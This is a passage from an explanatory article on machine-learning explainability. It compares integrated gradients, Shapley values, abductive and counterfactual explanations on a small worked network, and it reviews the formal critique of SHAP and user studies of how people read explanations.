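| Shapley values, background (0, 0) | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Shapley values, background the whole square | 0.513 | −0.047 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| Abductive explanation | fixed | free | fixed | fixed |

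At p, integrated gradients gives x2 a sizable negative score, but the abductive explanation leaves x2 free. Both are right, because raising x2 lowers score A on most of the way from (0, 0) to p, but no value of x2 changes the answer when x1 is fixed at 0.9. Integrated gradients explains how the score got from its baseline value to 0.8, while the abductive explanation shows which fixed features are enough to keep the answer.

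Disagreement between two methods is therefore not evidence against either. An explanation can be shown to be wrong only by showing that it incorrectly answers the question its method is meant to answer. This is possible for integrated gradients because the exact values can be computed.

### How far off sampled integrated gradients are

People normally estimate integrated gradients by taking the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. With four samples on the way to p, one in the middle of each quarter, h2 would appear to switch 3/4 of the way along instead of 5/7, giving scores of 1.125 and −0.375.

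ExactLine, which cuts a line into pieces on which the network is linear, removes this error. The gradient is constant on each piece, so the average is a finite sum with one gradient per piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to check the sampled version on three CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with a black image as the baseline. For the sampled version, they followed the usual advice to take enough samples for the scores to add up to roughly the right total.

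| Network | Average error of the usual estimate | Gradients for the exact result | Samples for 5% error, usual sum | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

A correct total evidently doesn't guarantee correct scores for individual pixels, since errors in different pixels can cancel. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, needed fewer samples on average but did worse on some images. The sample counts are somewhat too low because they leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples.

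Sotoudeh and Thakur report that cutting 100 lines took 21 seconds for the small network and about ten minutes for the large one. They also report that the official implementation of integrated gradients switched to the trapezoidal rule because of their findings.

Computing the scores exactly doesn't help with choosing a baseline. If the baseline is the center of the square, (0.5, 0.5), both hidden units stay on all the way to p, and the exact scores are 0.8 for x1 and 0 for x2.

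### The case against Shapley scores

A group of researchers in formal explanation goes further and argues that even exact Shapley scores can mislead people. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one minimal abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. By this definition, x2 is irrelevant at p, although its Shapley score there is not zero.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example in which the ranking comes out backwards. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

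| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output at the input (1, 1) is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees that output, so x2 is irrelevant. With all four inputs as background, v is 0.75 for the empty set, 1 for x1 alone, 1.25 for x2 alone and 1 for both. Adding x1 first raises v by 0.25 and adding it second lowers v by 0.25, so its Shapley score is the average, 0. Adding x2 first raises v by 0.5 and adding it second leaves v unchanged, so its score is 0.25.

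Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, write the first two outputs as 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, with α = 0.25 in the table. For every α, the score of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is α. Changing these two outputs, which occur only when x1 is 0, can therefore make the irrelevant feature x2 look arbitrarily important.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, show that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in a decision tree with only yes-or-no features and answers. The revised article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives the example of a college that predicts how many activities each student will join. For honors students the prediction is always 1. For other students it is 0, unless they study arts, in which case it is 7 for those from urban homes and 4 for the rest. Take an honors student from an urban home who studies sciences. Her honors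 status alone guarantees the prediction, but its Shapley score is 0, while her field of study gets −0.5 and her home 0.08. If we change the 7 and 4 to 3 and 2, honors status becomes the top feature with 0.28, even though the prediction for honors students is still always 1.

The same article checks every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features for a list of such problems. One problem occurred in more than 99% of the functions, two others in more than 55% and another in 1.9%. The worst case, in which every relevant feature scores 0 and every irrelevant one doesn't, never occurred among these functions. No one would ever train most of them, so the percentages don't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

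The student example depends on treating class labels as numbers and averaging them, which makes no sense for classes such as species of iris. People usually apply SHAP to a neural network's score or probability instead. But the critique still applies, because *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends it to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, which include every ReLU network. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) extends it to Shapley values that use a single baseline.

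### Replies to the critique

Direct published replies from defenders of Shapley values are hard to find. The critics' own *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the most obvious objection, that Shapley scores and formal relevance measure different things, so a mismatch is not a flaw. The critics answer that people have justified Shapley scores on the grounds that a score of 0 means a feature contributes nothing, which is wrong if a feature that decides the prediction can score 0.

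Shapley scores are a reasonable summary of how an output differs from the average output, but a poor way to find out which features the output depends on. In the example above, the 0 for x1 is the correct average of two effects that cancel, but a user who takes it to mean that x1 doesn't matter will be wrong.

A newsletter essay, Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, gives a practical defense but does not address the formal critique. It argues that one case where a method misleads people is no reason to abandon it, just as one accident with a toaster is no reason to give up toasters. For a linear model, a SHAP score is the feature's coefficient times its value, minus the feature's average effect, which is what most people would expect. In the author's experience, different importance methods usually give a consistent picture. The essay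 concedes that interpretation is harder when features interact, and the critics' examples all rely on interactions, as in the two-input model, where x2 has an effect only when x1 is 0.

Marques-Silva and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but redefining v(S), the value of a feature set S, as 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score 0. In the worked network, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0 at p. At q, each scores 0.5 because both must stay fixed to guarantee the prediction.

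Checking so many sets with a verifier would take too long, so their tool, nuSHAP, counts a set as sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts it, which doesn't prove that the set is sufficient. They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten data tables and on handwritten digits, using the same samples for both, and found essentially no correlation among the top features. The result shows how much the rankings depend on the definition of importance, but not which ranking is better, because the comparison uses nuSHAP's own definition as the reference. Marques-Silva was still arguing for the new scores at a conference in July 2026 (*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, 2026).

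Other critics doubt that Shapley's formula suits explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in 2020 that fixing its mathematical problems requires causal reasoning, and that the formula does not naturally suit what people want from explanations. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) say it is debatable whether its axioms are relevant to feature importance, and they recommend looking at other ways to divide a game's value.

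### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is an input close to the original that gets a different answer. For q, (0.64, 0.16) would do, because score A there is 0.48. It is one point just across the boundary, where a region describes the near side. Anyone can check it by running the network once, whereas a region needs a proof. (Showing that no closer counterfactual exists needs a proof too.)

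A single counterfactual point doesn't show how far an input can vary around it without changing class. Suppose the network in the worked example judges loan applications, class B means approval, and an applicant at q learns that raising x2 from 0.1 to 0.3 would be enough for approval. If the applicant raises x2 to 0.9 instead, the network classifies the application as A again, because with x1 at 0.7, class B covers only x2 values from 0.2 to 0.8. A region around the counterfactual would have included those limits.

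Counterfactuals are also connected to abductive explanations through contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the answer when only those features vary. At p the only contrastive explanation is {x1}, and at q there are two, {x1} and {x2}. *Explainability is Not a Game* cites a theorem that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets containing at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. So the abductive explanation at q must fix both features, while the one at p fixes only x1.

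### What slows readers down

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested which kinds of complexity make an explanation harder to use. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed data from the 452 who passed the practice questions. In each question, participants saw a set of rules, a recommendation and some facts about an alien, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. A typical rule specified what the alien wants to eat on a rainy weekend. Half of the experiments were about recipes, and the other half had the same structure but were about medicines.

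| Change to the explanation | Change in seconds, recipes | Change in seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more item in a rule's conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Writing new concepts out in full instead of defining them | −15.3 | −11.8 |

Neither the effect of longer conclusions nor the effect of repetition for medicines was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Accuracy changed little, perhaps because participants had to prioritize it over speed and the study had excluded people who failed the practice questions. The researchers were surprised that participants were faster and more satisfied when a rule spelled out "coughing or checking the news" each time instead of defining a new word for it.

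These results suggest that shortening a region's description is worth the computing time. At three to four seconds a line, cutting the heart-attack formulas from 51 inequalities to about six would save roughly two and a half minutes of reading. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the ten lines that Narayanan and colleagues tested, and an inequality with several coefficients probably takes longer to read than a rule about the weather. The finding about new concepts is also a reason not to shorten inequalities by inventing combined features that the reader then has to learn.

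Some earlier studies that they review tested explanations closer to regions. Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2016 that people described local decision boundaries faster and more accurately from a set of independent rules than from a list in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones fail. Hayete and Bienkowska reported in 2004 that people preferred decision trees that test one feature at a time to trees that test weighted combinations of features. This preference favors boxes over regions with slanted sides, even though slanted regions can cover more inputs.

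### Whether explanations improve decisions

A computer can check that an answer follows from a rule, but it matters more whether an explanation helps someone make a better decision. On that question, a recent study of Shapley scores, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), had discouraging results. In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five data sets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and fraud. They saw a model's risk score, with or without an explanation, and decided whether the case was a risk. The explanations used eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they treat missing features.

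Across 3,735 reviews, no version made the participants more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The researchers see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Standard measures of explanation quality, such as how few features an explanation emphasizes, also did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful.

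A proof could make this problem worse. It shows only that the network would give the same answer to similar inputs, and that answer may be wrong. But "guaranteed" sounds like a statement about the patient or the transaction.

Engineers who work with formal methods also have trouble reading the results. In a survey at Bosch, *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) found that automotive engineers had difficulty with formal notation and with interpreting what a verification tool reports. The study also tested explanations of the tool's counterexamples on engineers who knew formal methods. Its plan, *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021), called for comparing the same people before and after they saw the explanations, with no control group, because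 so few engineers at the company had the necessary background. This design can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of practice.

None of these studies gave people a region, a boundary picture or a counterfactual from a neural network, so they are only indirect evidence about such explanations. A direct test could show one group a region and another group feature scores, then ask both to predict the network's answers to new inputs. Regions describe exactly which inputs get the same answer, so they should help people make these predictions well, but only if people can understand them.

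### Age and distance compared with pixels

Readers can judge an explanation most easily when they already know something about the features. A pilot can say whether an aircraft at a certain distance should trigger a sharp turn, and a doctor can object if a model predicts higher risk at lower blood pressure. But people have no basis for judging whether the brightness of one particular pixel should be below 0.3.

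People can judge pixels only as a picture, and a picture loses most of what makes a region useful. It can show which 181 pixels an explanation fixes, but not a relation among them or how far each of the other pixels may vary. Shapley values lose less when shown as a heat map, because there is only one per pixel.

Familiar features also make it easier to choose the range of changes that a proof should cover. For cholesterol, a user might choose the measurement error of the blood test. For pixels, researchers usually apply the same ε to the whole image. However, gradients depend on a feature's units. If a data set records age in months instead of years, the gradient for age becomes twelve times smaller, while integrated gradients, Shapley values and the region stay the same.

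Counterfactuals depend even more on what the features mean. An applicant can't become younger, so a counterfactual that lowers age is useless as advice, although it may reveal that the network discriminates by age. When the features are familiar, people may also be tempted to draw conclusions about the world from an explanation of a model. For example, if a network links low blood pressure to heart attacks, that isn't evidence that one causes the other.

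An image classifier can have meaningful inputs too, if someone describes changes to the image in terms that people use. For example, an exact slice along the line from a clear digit to a foggy one gives the amount of fog at which the classifier's answer first changes. A person can use that number without looking at pixels, but it applies to only one image and one kind of fog.
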